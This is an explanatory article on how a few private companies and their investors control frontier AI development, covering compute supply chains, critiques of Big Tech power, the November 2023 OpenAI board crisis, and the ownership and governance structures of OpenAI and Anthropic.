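# Private control of AI development and the commercial incentives to accelerate it

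## Who builds frontier AI, and how private companies came to lead

Private companies train nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A small group of them, mostly American and some Chinese, decide what those systems can do, who may use them and when a stronger version comes out. Critics say that a handful of firms hold power over an important technology and nobody outside can check it, and that the firms compete so hard that they build and release systems faster than is safe. The two best-known statements of the case are *Make no mistake—AI is owned by Big Tech* (2023), by Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker in MIT Technology Review, and *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), by Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman in Foreign Affairs.

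### Frontier models and the four layers beneath a product

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it is far from one now. A frontier model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, computers adjust these parameters little by little as they process huge quantities of text, images and other data. A company that trains frontier models is an AI developer.

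Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, which means both the chips and data centres and the amount of calculation they perform. Bremmer and Suleyman estimate that the frontier models of 2023 used five billion times as much compute as the leading models of a decade earlier. Using a finished model to answer customers' questions takes additional compute.

*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, divides the industry into five layers: computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. Counting data as part of the model layer, where developers use it, leaves four layers: chips, cloud, models and applications.

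An ordinary request passes through all of them. An office worker might ask Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to sort out a spreadsheet. Copilot is the application, and software behind it sends the task to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft itself, as the commentator Michael Parekh describes in *AI: Microsoft's Copilot evolving to 'a Costco of AI'* (2026). The model runs in a data centre, often rented by its developer, that holds many thousands of specialised chips.

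Those chips are most likely Nvidia's. The American company accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI. Google and Amazon design their own chips and supply much of the rest, and China's Huawei has a small but growing share. Designing chips is a separate business from making them, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC needs machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and the finished processors need memory from firms such as SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea.

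Cloud providers buy chips in bulk, put them in data centres and rent out the compute. The three largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Oracle and Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, have also become major suppliers to AI developers. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a market newsletter's tally of signed compute contracts, puts OpenAI's commitments at $730.4 billion and Anthropic's at $671.5 billion. These totals are closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because the tally takes the contracts at face value and includes "up to" amounts that the companies may never spend. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing gives firmer numbers. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that the company committed at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, and owes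 the money whether or not it uses the capacity. ServerNews (2026), in *Anthropic арендовала у Microsoft ИИ-мощности ещё на $4,3 млрд*, adds $120.5 billion for SpaceX.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in model development. Meta, Microsoft and Musk's xAI also train large models, as do Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, ByteDance and Tencent in China. Many developers keep their models on their own or rented servers and let customers send requests over the internet. Others publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

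Applications are the products people see, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, Microsoft's Copilot, and the Chinese messaging service WeChat, into which Tencent has built its own model. A newcomer can enter this market by paying for access to another company's model instead of training one.

Some companies work at one layer and others at nearly all of them. Frost and colleagues mapped the 20 largest AI firms and found Nvidia, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance at most or all of the five layers they distinguish. They count a firm as present even if it builds something only for its own use, which is why Apple and Meta appear at so many layers. TSMC, ASML and SK Hynix supply only hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models and applications but have little presence of their own in chips or cloud.

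Stanford HAI notes that in 2025 OpenAI joined the investment firms SoftBank and MGX and the cloud company Oracle in Stargate, a venture that plans to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion on American data centres by 2029.

Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta often come up in arguments about AI and power. "Big Tech" here refers chiefly to these four, as large platform and cloud companies that predate the current AI boom. The term does not include OpenAI or Anthropic, however large they have grown.

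### Why training left the universities

Universities did much of the early work in AI and still publish a great deal of it, but they rarely train the leading models. By Stanford HAI's count, the research group Epoch AI's list of notable models for 2025 includes 87 from industry, five from collaborations between industry and academia, and one from academia alone. Google alone produced 191 of the models listed between 2014 and 2025, while Stanford and Tsinghua, the most prolific universities, produced 26 each. Epoch's staff pick the entries by hand, for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for heavy citation. Universities still train models, but very few of those models now make the list.

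The usual explanation starts around 2012, when researchers were finding that existing algorithms worked much better with more data and compute. *Artificial Power* (AI Now Institute, 2025) recounts that the large technology companies already had both and quickly hired the people who knew how to use them. Their laboratories then became a dominant presence at the main machine-learning conferences, which pulled the rest of the field towards the same large-scale methods. AI Now is a fierce critic of these companies, but the economics it relies on are not especially controversial. Frost and colleagues, writing for the Bank for International Settlements, also argue that entry takes a large upfront investment and that unit costs then fall as the business grows.

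Academic funding never reached that scale. The median US federal grant for AI between 2013 and 2024 was $304,000, according to Stanford HAI. Kak, West and Whittaker wrote in 2023 that a large AI system could cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and develop. It would take about a thousand median grants to reach $300 million, and by the time a university had assembled them it would need more, since the compute behind the most powerful models had been growing roughly tenfold a year. A company can keep up with that growth by borrowing against future sales or raising money from investors, which a university department can't do.

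Public money and public research drove earlier technologies of comparable importance, including nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, as Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations points out in *The AI Balance of Power*. For AI, Segal compares more than $109 billion of US private investment in 2024 with roughly $3.3 billion of federal non-defence research and development in fiscal year 2025, a ratio of about 33 to 1.

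Newer and broader figures from Stanford HAI show the same pattern. US government spending on AI grants and contracts, including defence, rose from about $80 million in 2013 to about $5.9 billion in 2024. But private investment came to $285.9 billion in 2025 alone, fourteen times what the government spent on those grants and contracts from 2013 to 2024. The comparison is rough, because private investment pays for products and sales staff as well as research and the years don't match, but the gap is wide enough that it would remain even after a large correction.

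Governments are also building their own AI capacity. Stanford HAI counts 44 state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia in 2025, up from three in 2018, with 41 in North America and 85 in China. But private owners still hold most of the world's large-scale AI compute, and some projects described as national are partnerships with Nvidia or OpenAI. A few non-profits also build competitive models on small budgets. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters because its training data was carefully selected.

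As AI development moved into companies, outsiders also came to see less of it. In 2020, developers of notable models published their training code about as often as they withheld it. In 2025, they withheld it for 80 of 95 models, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how many parameters their largest models have or how much data they were trained on. Academics have to check safety claims about these models largely from the outside. This is part of what critics mean when they say nobody can check the companies' power.

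### Who wrote the two essays

Bremmer and Suleyman published their essay first, on 16 August 2023. Bremmer is a political scientist who founded Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and was then chief executive of Inflection AI, a start-up that trained its own models. Inflection was one of seven developers that had made voluntary safety pledges the month before. The essay discloses this and says such pledges are no substitute for binding law. It also calls for governments to bring technology companies into international negotiations on AI, which matters because Suleyman's own company would have had a claim to a seat.

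Microsoft hired Suleyman in March 2024 to lead a new division called Microsoft AI, Neowin reports. Two years later the company handed the Copilot product to another executive so that Suleyman could concentrate on building frontier models and, eventually, "superintelligence", a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every field. Nadella and Suleyman set out a plan in *Announcing Copilot leadership update* to deliver such models over the next five years. Until then, Microsoft had relied mainly on OpenAI, in which it had invested $13 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

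Suleyman still holds the post and still voices some of the same worries as in 2023. The essay warned that systems able to improve themselves "should give everyone pause". *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he was calling AI that improves AI a dangerous capability.

Kak, West and Whittaker, whose essay appeared on 5 December 2023, wrote as critics of the industry. West is managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit that studies the power of technology companies, and had co-written its 2023 report on the subject with Kak. Whittaker wrote *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), which AI Now later drew on for its history of how the companies hired AI talent.

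The timing explains a lot about it. In late November, OpenAI's board had tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, supported Altman and offered jobs to any staff who wanted to leave, and he was soon back in charge. The three authors had argued for about five years that AI depended on Big Tech, and newspapers around the world had just covered an example. Suleyman now works for Microsoft, one of the companies whose dominance they object to in their essay.

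### Two claims that need separating

Both essays say that a few companies control AI and that those companies are under pressure to go faster, and they tend to make the two claims together. Kak, West and Whittaker write that "those with the money make the rules" and that the same firms are in a race to the bottom, in which each company becomes less cautious because its rivals might. Bremmer and Suleyman expect a handful of private businesses to determine AI's course for some years, and they see "irresistible incentives" for governments as much as companies to push the technology forward.

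The first claim is about control, which is the ability to decide what a company builds, releases or withholds. Control can come from shares, votes, contracts, supply or law, and people outside the company can have it. It differs from concentration, which is the degree to which a few companies account for most of a market or resource. A highly concentrated industry could still be subject to a strong regulator.

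The second claim is about incentives, and its truth does not depend on the first. A single company with no rivals would have a great deal of control over AI but little commercial reason to hurry, while thirty evenly matched companies might all feel they had to rush, even though each had little control. Breaking up the largest firms could therefore reduce their control but make the race worse, and an agreement among them to slow down might ease the race but increase their control. The two claims also need different evidence. Ownership records and cloud contracts can help establish who makes the decisions, but the evidence on whether competition makes companies hurry has to come from what they did when a rival was about to overtake them.

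## The argument that Big Tech owns AI

Kak, West and Whittaker wrote *Make no mistake—AI is owned by Big Tech* mainly about control. They also accuse the companies of releasing systems before they are ready, but they spend a sentence on it and give no separate evidence. Most of the essay is about how three cloud providers came to hold power over start-ups that they don't own. The authors don't number their steps, but the argument has six premises:

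1. The dominant way to improve AI is to build ever larger systems.
2. Microsoft, Amazon and Google hold the compute, the data and the access to customers that this method needs.
3. Start-ups that want to build or sell large models therefore depend on these three companies.
4. Dependence of this kind gives the three companies control over the start-ups.
5. Open-source AI does not remove the dependence.
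6. Government policy tends to entrench the same companies instead of restraining them.

If all six hold, the companies that dominated the internet before the AI boom will dominate AI as well, unless governments step in.

The argument relies mostly on the step from dependence to control. An office depends on its electricity supplier, but the supplier has no say in what the office does, because it has to serve everyone and doesn't care how the power is used. Dependence becomes control when a supplier can refuse to supply, wants something from the customer besides payment, and knows that the customer would struggle to find another supplier.

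The deals that Kak, West and Whittaker describe come close to this. OpenAI had given Microsoft an exclusive licence to its models in return for computing infrastructure. Amazon had agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, which promised to use Amazon's Trainium chips. Sam Altman was seeking Saudi and Emirati money for a hardware venture to rival Nvidia. Kak, West and Whittaker take this as a sign that people inside the industry knew how few alternatives they had, and see no clear way to make money from AI except by bundling it with cloud services, which would send the profits back to the same three firms.

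### From universities to start-ups

Much of this argument first appeared two years earlier, as a criticism of how universities do AI research. In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) argued that the celebrated advances of the previous decade came mainly from concentrated data and compute, and owed little to fundamental scientific breakthroughs. Academics who wanted to work on modern AI therefore needed the companies that held those resources, which gave the companies influence over what academics studied. Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*, a summary of the paper, lists some of the ties Whittaker had in mind, including company-sponsored PhD programmes, company offices on campus and a partnership between Amazon and the US National Science Foundation to define "fairness".

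Whittaker compares technology companies to the American military during the Cold War, when it influenced academic science and punished some dissenters. Whittaker adds that the companies fund and promote their weakest critics. A company can influence research without giving orders, because a researcher who relies on its computers has a reason to avoid questions it would dislike.

In the 2023 essay, start-ups take the place of universities. Start-ups have more alternatives than academics do, because they can earn revenue and raise money from other investors. They may also have something the cloud provider lacks, a possibility the 2021 paper barely allows for. Evidence of this comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018, accused the company of abandoning its non-profit mission and Microsoft of helping it. The case made many private messages public,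 and the technology news site GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of the documents.

In June 2019 Microsoft had one of the world's largest clouds, yet its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Bill Gates and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the next month, after Nadella and Scott concluded that the start-up's work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives. Microsoft needed OpenAI's researchers as well as its own compute to become a leader. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified in 2026 that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". In an internal email of April 2022 he worried that Microsoft would end up like IBM, whose early partnership on personal computers had helped build Microsoft's business.

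In *Artificial Power*, written for the AI Now Institute, Brennan, Kak and West (2025) updated the argument after new companies had failed to displace the old ones. OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Inflection had all looked like possible challengers. The institute's list of the main players in 2025 still includes OpenAI and Anthropic, along with the large company backing each, but no longer includes Stability AI or Inflection.

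The report also responds to the objection that cheaper models might free start-ups from the cloud providers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the compute cost. Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17% in a day, while Amazon's and Meta's rose. The AI Now Institute argues that this happened because cloud companies gain either way. While compute is scarce, they control a limited supply. If models become more efficient, their own costs fall, people use AI more, and they can sell it to the customers they already have.

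This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, since both expensive and cheap compute count as evidence for it. A better test is whether leading AI developers find large suppliers outside the three cloud providers, or reach customers without them. The institute had already conceded a move from exclusive partnerships towards "mutual dependence". If each side needs the other, the cloud provider can't simply dictate terms.

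### Twelve start-ups and their suppliers

The most direct evidence on whether start-ups depend on Big Tech comes from *The real winners of the AI Race*, published in July 2025 by the Dutch research organisation SOMO. The report maps where each of the 12 most valuable generative AI start-ups got its chips, computing infrastructure, data, data workers and capital, and how it sold its models.

Eleven of the 12 start-ups used Nvidia chips. Ten relied on Amazon, Microsoft or Google for the infrastructure to train and run their models, and nine sold their models through those companies' platforms. The last figure understates their dependence. Of the three start-ups whose models were not on the platforms, Inflection had already lost most of its staff to Microsoft, which had also bought its intellectual property, and Adept had lost the same to Amazon. Only Aleph Alpha, a German company, had stayed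 mostly independent of the big companies, and it had stopped trying to build large models.

Three companies had tried other ways of getting compute. Aleph Alpha built a modest data centre and added capacity from Oracle and other smaller providers. Hugging Face trained its Bloom model on a French public supercomputer, but trained a later model, StarCoder, on Amazon's infrastructure. Musk's xAI obtained Nvidia chips through his ownership of X and Tesla, rented compute from Amazon and Oracle, and then built a very large data centre in Memphis. SOMO concludes that only small projects and start-ups owned by the world's richest man can use these alternatives.

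SOMO also gives an example of control over access to customers. The European Parliament chose Anthropic's Claude to run its historical archives, but it could choose only among models on Amazon's cloud, because the EU institutions had a procurement agreement with Amazon. A developer whose model wasn't on Amazon's cloud could not win the Parliament as a customer, however good the model was.

The counts support the premise about dependence fairly well. SOMO recorded whether a start-up used a supplier, but not how much it bought or how quickly it could have switched. SOMO does cite the French competition authority's finding that the large cloud providers make leaving expensive and technically difficult, which is some evidence about switching. The sample consisted of the most valuable start-ups, which raised the most money, much of it from Big Tech, so they may be more closely tied to Big Tech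 than the average start-up. The counts also can't show whether Amazon or Microsoft ever used its position to change what a start-up built. For evidence of that, Kak, West and Whittaker relied on what had just happened at OpenAI.

### Five days in November 2023

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI and its for-profit subsidiary, and the board's duty was to the mission of developing AI to benefit humanity. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI but had no seat on the board. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had prepared a report at the request of other directors. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AI, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), a local news site that covered Sutskever's testimony.

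Four directors voted to dismiss Altman: Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, on the evening of Thursday 16 November that she would be interim chief executive. On Friday, Murati rang Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman, GeekWire reports. Nobody had consulted Microsoft. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as a director. Brockman, the head of research Jakub Pachocki and several other researchers resigned within hours. In a statement the same day, Nadella promised to stand by the partnership and Murati's team (Microsoft, 2023).

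On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had one idea. By the evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., ready to file when the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft estimated that it would cost about $25 billion to hire OpenAI's staff and match their pay and the shares they had not yet received.

Altman and the board failed to agree on his return, and by Sunday the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Altman, Brockman and some colleagues would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. On Monday 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board resigned. The signers included Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

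Altman spent Tuesday negotiating over a new board and asked Microsoft's executives by text what they thought of the candidates. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, who had sat on Amazon's board. He testified that he objected because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, as GeekWire reports from an unredacted copy of the messages. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers was "too risky". Altman said he would accept Summers anyway and asked whether Microsoft could live with it. OpenAI announced Altman's return that night, with a board of Summers, D'Angelo and the software executive Bret Taylor.

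### Who brought Altman back?

Kak, West and Whittaker argue that the episode "proves our case" that commercial deals give Big Tech profound control over AI. But most of the private record did not become public until 2026.

At the trial, Nadella described the job offers as a response to plans by OpenAI's staff to leave in large numbers. He said he didn't want recruiters to hire them away. Courthouse News reports that he also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or going to Google or xAI. Sutskever said he had changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. Neither man described Microsoft ordering the board to do anything.

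Toner's testimony is more useful, because she was one of the people under pressure and had no reason to flatter Microsoft or Altman. She said that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" for the board and made the employees' threat to leave much more credible (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Resigning would normally have cost many OpenAI employees a good deal, since they had shares that they had not yet received. The board might have guessed that most of them would sign a letter and then stay, but that was a risky assumption once Microsoft had promised to hire everyone.

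The staff and Microsoft both mattered, but the staff probably mattered more. If they had been content to work for Shear, Microsoft could have hired Altman, Brockman and a few researchers, and the board would have kept the company. Without Microsoft, the board would still have faced a letter from 97% of its workforce, whom other companies would have been glad to hire, and that might have been enough. Senior people had begun to resign on the Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. Within two days, Microsoft took away most of the risk of leaving.

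This supports part of the essay's argument. Microsoft, a rich company with no seat on the board, helped overturn the board's most important decision and then gave its opinion on who should sit on the new board. "Those with the money make the rules" is a fair description, if slightly too strong. But according to the argument from dependence, Microsoft could control OpenAI because OpenAI needed its computers, and no witness quoted in these reports describes a threat to cut them off. Microsoft used offers of money and jobs, which Google could have made too. Microsoft's supply of compute and its licence to OpenAI's technology probably did make its offer more attractive than a rival's, because the staff could have continued much the same work.

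Microsoft's influence also had limits. It learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes beforehand and could not prevent it. Summers joined the board despite Smith's doubts, and D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, stayed on it. Nadella testified that the discussions about directors had started with Altman and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. That is true, but ignoring them on the Tuesday would have been risky.

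A less famous episode in the court documents fits the premise better. Murati testified that in 2022 the goal people cited most often inside OpenAI was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott wanted to see that figure before Microsoft made its next investment, of up to $10 billion. GeekWire reports that OpenAI expanded its sales operation and its business for corporate customers. This is closer to control over what a company builds than choosing its chief executive is. OpenAI needed Microsoft's money to pay for compute, and it changed its work to get it. The account is second-hand, since Murati was repeating what Altman said the Microsoft executives had said, and GeekWire notes that Musk's lawyers selected the documents to support his case. OpenAI's leaders may well have wanted the revenue anyway.

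In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late, so the verdict did little to settle how far Microsoft had controlled OpenAI.

### Open models and public policy

Kak, West and Whittaker argued that open-source AI would not break the pattern. The label covered everything from Meta's comparatively closed Llama 2 to Pythia, a much more open set of models from the non-profit group EleutherAI, and many open projects ran on computing credits or revenue-sharing deals with the same large companies. Whittaker and West expanded on this with David Gray Widder in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Nature, 2024). They accept that open AI can offer transparency and lets people reuse and extend existing models, but they find that openness alone does not change the concentration of power. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the open-model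 ecosystem, reaches the same conclusion from earlier research, which found that compute, data and expertise create hierarchies among open developers too.

This is right about training, because publishing a model's parameters doesn't give anyone the chips to train the next one. It is less convincing about use. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers still needs to buy chips, but no developer can withdraw the model, raise its price or change how it behaves. Cloud providers can also profit from open models they had no part in making. When DeepSeek's models became popular, Microsoft hurried to host them, even though they competed with OpenAI's.

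The essay gives a British example of policy entrenching these companies. In late November 2023 Microsoft announced a £2.5 billion investment in British cloud infrastructure, and the prime minister praised it. Kak, West and Whittaker called this "a clear attempt to blunt an investigation" of the cloud market by the Competition and Markets Authority.

If that was the aim, it didn't work on the authority's inquiry group, which found in 2025 that the dominance of Amazon and Microsoft was harming competition and singled out Microsoft's software licensing, according to Reuters' *Microsoft faces second major UK investigation* (2026). The next step looks more like what the essay predicted. The group had recommended a process that could lead to binding rules, but in March 2026 the authority accepted voluntary commitments from the two companies on the fees for moving data out of their clouds and on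 making the clouds work with other services, according to Kirkwood's *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (2026). It also opened a new investigation into Microsoft's business software. None of this shows that the £2.5 billion led to the softer outcome. A regulator can prefer voluntary commitments because they are quicker, and one case can't establish a general tendency.

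### What has weakened by 2026

The premise about scale has held up well. AI developers would have had little reason to sign their compute contracts if they had found a way to stay at the frontier without scale.

The claim that Microsoft, Amazon and Google hold everything a developer needs has weakened a lot now that Oracle and SpaceX also sell compute. The part about access to customers was doubtful even when the essay appeared, because ChatGPT had reached 100 million users within two months of its release in November 2022, and people came to it directly. OpenAI's revenue then grew from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to GeekWire, so selling AI itself turned out to be a business. It is unclear whether that business is profitable. S&P Global (2026) found that leading developers had committed to spending several times even their most optimistic long-term revenue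 forecasts, and expected more of the weaker ones to end up as Inflection did.

Start-ups still depend on large suppliers, but the leading developers no longer depend on a single one. "Three years ago, we relied on a single compute provider," OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in early 2026. Anthropic has also spread its orders among several suppliers. Enormous contracts still tie both companies to their suppliers, but the suppliers are tied to them too, because a cloud provider that has built data centres for one of them would find it very expensive to lose the business. It is hard to describe OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion by the spring of 2026, as the essay's "small entity". Much less has changed for young companies with little money since SOMO did its count.

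This makes the argument from dependence to control weaker for the largest AI developers than it was in 2023. Microsoft's non-voting place on OpenAI's board, which the essay mentions, did not last. Meyer (2024) reports in *It's for the best that Microsoft and Apple won't be observing OpenAI's board meetings* that by July 2024 Microsoft was no longer going to attend. In 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive and that OpenAI could sell its products on any cloud.

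Kak, West and Whittaker had expected other companies to see what happened to OpenAI and fall in line. But OpenAI itself sought more cloud suppliers, and in November 2025 signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new cloud services only in a restructuring that needed Microsoft's approval, and as part of that deal OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

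## Who can tell an AI company what to do

By 2023 Microsoft had a licence from OpenAI, a claim on its future profits, a contract to supply it with compute and plenty of money to offer. Each gave Microsoft a different kind of influence, though it never owned OpenAI in the ordinary sense. People tend to call all of this influence "ownership", which makes it hard to see who could stop a company from releasing a model or make it release one sooner.

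### Five sources of control

Apart from government orders, outsiders can gain control over an AI company through shares, votes, contract rights, the supply of compute, or a body set up to protect the company's mission.

A share is a claim on part of a company's value. Its owner can usually sell it and gains when the company does well, but owning a share does not by itself give someone the right to tell anyone what to do.

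Shareholders can direct an AI company indirectly, by voting. They elect the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive, who runs the company. Each share normally has one vote, but a company can issue several classes of share and give some many votes and others none.

A contract right is a promise by the company that a court can enforce. An investor might ask for a licence to the company's models, a cut of its revenue or a veto over certain deals. These rights are narrow, but their holder doesn't need a majority to use them.

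A compute supplier can decide who gets chips when they are scarce, and can ask for something in return for supplying more. A contract protects an AI developer only for capacity the supplier has already promised.

A mission body is a foundation, trust or committee that must serve a stated purpose instead of the investors. Its powers depend on the company's charter and other legal agreements, and may include choosing directors or halting the release of a model.

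Contract rights are the hardest of these to see from outside, because companies seldom publish them. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study published by US Federal Trade Commission staff in January 2025, covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the separate partnerships Amazon and Google have with Anthropic. It uses documents that the Commission ordered the companies to hand over.

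The cloud providers had obtained large equity stakes and some rights to a share of revenue. They also had varying rights to be consulted, to control certain decisions and to be an exclusive partner. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud, so a good part of each investment came back to the investor as sales. Some terms gave the cloud providers sensitive technical and business information about companies they competed with. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for a developer to switch supplier and for other companies to get compute and engineers. The staff were gathering facts and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

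### Microsoft's contracts and OpenAI's foundation

Through its first investment in OpenAI, in July 2019, Microsoft became the company's exclusive cloud provider and gained a preferred position in selling OpenAI's technology. Microsoft got no say in choosing the board of OpenAI's non-profit, and OpenAI capped what investors could earn.

Unusually, OpenAI also excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI) from Microsoft's licence. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and the non-profit's board would decide when the company had built it. On paper, a few directors with no shares could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most valuable future models. They probably would not have dared to while Microsoft was supplying the compute.

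In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the interests of shareholders. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has 26% of the shares and can appoint and remove every director. Microsoft owned slightly more, roughly 27% by its own account when it announced the deal, but had no power to choose directors.

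Microsoft gained stronger contract rights in its new agreement with OpenAI, which extended its licence to 2032 and included models built after AGI. The agreement also required an independent panel to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, so OpenAI's board could no longer end Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI on its own. In return, OpenAI got more freedom to choose suppliers.

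The restructuring also gave the foundation's Safety and Security Committee the power to demand changes to safety procedures and to halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. These powers are set out in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general. Normally, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee has to intervene to change that decision.

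OpenAI has also been preparing to list its shares. In June 2026, Axios wrote in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that OpenAI would probably make its own filing public before Anthropic set a price. Selling shares to the public would not by itself end the foundation's power to choose directors, but the foundation's decisions could then disappoint many more shareholders.

### What Anthropic's prospectus shows

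Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and it is the best-documented case because of its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. On 20 November 2026, it announced that it had completed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

Those shares are Class A, with one vote each. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes four other classes. Class N, mostly for business partners, has the same economic value but no votes except where the law requires them. A company formed by the seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which always has 50.1% of the general vote. A single Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic's mission body, elect and remove a majority of the directors. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which vote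 on only a few matters.

Earlier reports about who owns Anthropic need some correction. In June, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) used court documents to put Google's stake at about 14%, with a contractual cap of 15%, and estimated Amazon's in the mid-to-high teens. The final prospectus gives Google 13.4% and Amazon 14.6%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Both stakes are non-voting. The prospectus percentages seem to count only shares that Anthropic has already issued. Google's stake is worth closer to 10% of the $1.5 trillion valuation that Lichtenberg quotes, and Amazon's closer to 11%.

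Amazon also holds notes that can be converted into more shares. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6%, but it can't convert while its stake is above 12%, a limit it chose not to waive for the listing. Converting them would not give Amazon more votes as long as the new shares were Class N.

The trust has the power to choose four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reports that the trust had filled only three of those seats in early October 2026, although it is usually described as having filled all four. The other three directors were the chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, who is president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors with preferred shares had elected. Under the charter then in force, Dario Amodei would have broken a tie, so the trust's directors could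 have lost a vote that split the board evenly. The trust could have filled the empty seat at any time.

The listing changed how the other three seats are filled. The founders now decide those elections with their 50.1%, so investors can no longer choose a director on their own. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they will generally not affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote".

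Some also claim that shareholders with 85% of the votes can remove the trust. In the October charter, loops found nothing that would let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special share required its own consent, and loops inferred that any means of dissolving the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Anthropic published that agreement with its filing later that month. Whatever threshold applies, outside investors could not assemble 85% of today's general vote, because the founders hold more than half of it. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

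The founders have to act as a group. Each owns only about 2% of the company, and if most of them can't agree, their special share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Their share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. When the founders' share disappears, Anthropic will elect directors in three groups for three-year terms, which makes hostile takeovers slower, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing.

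Amazon and Google have more influence through contracts and supply. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the 33 exhibits Anthropic published with its first filing. Google can make $30 billion of its promised funding depend on revenue targets, but Anthropic blacked out the targets, so outsiders can't tell how hard they will be to meet. Some of Amazon's funding depends on how much computing capacity arrives. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent. The notes pay 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "breach period" under the contract.

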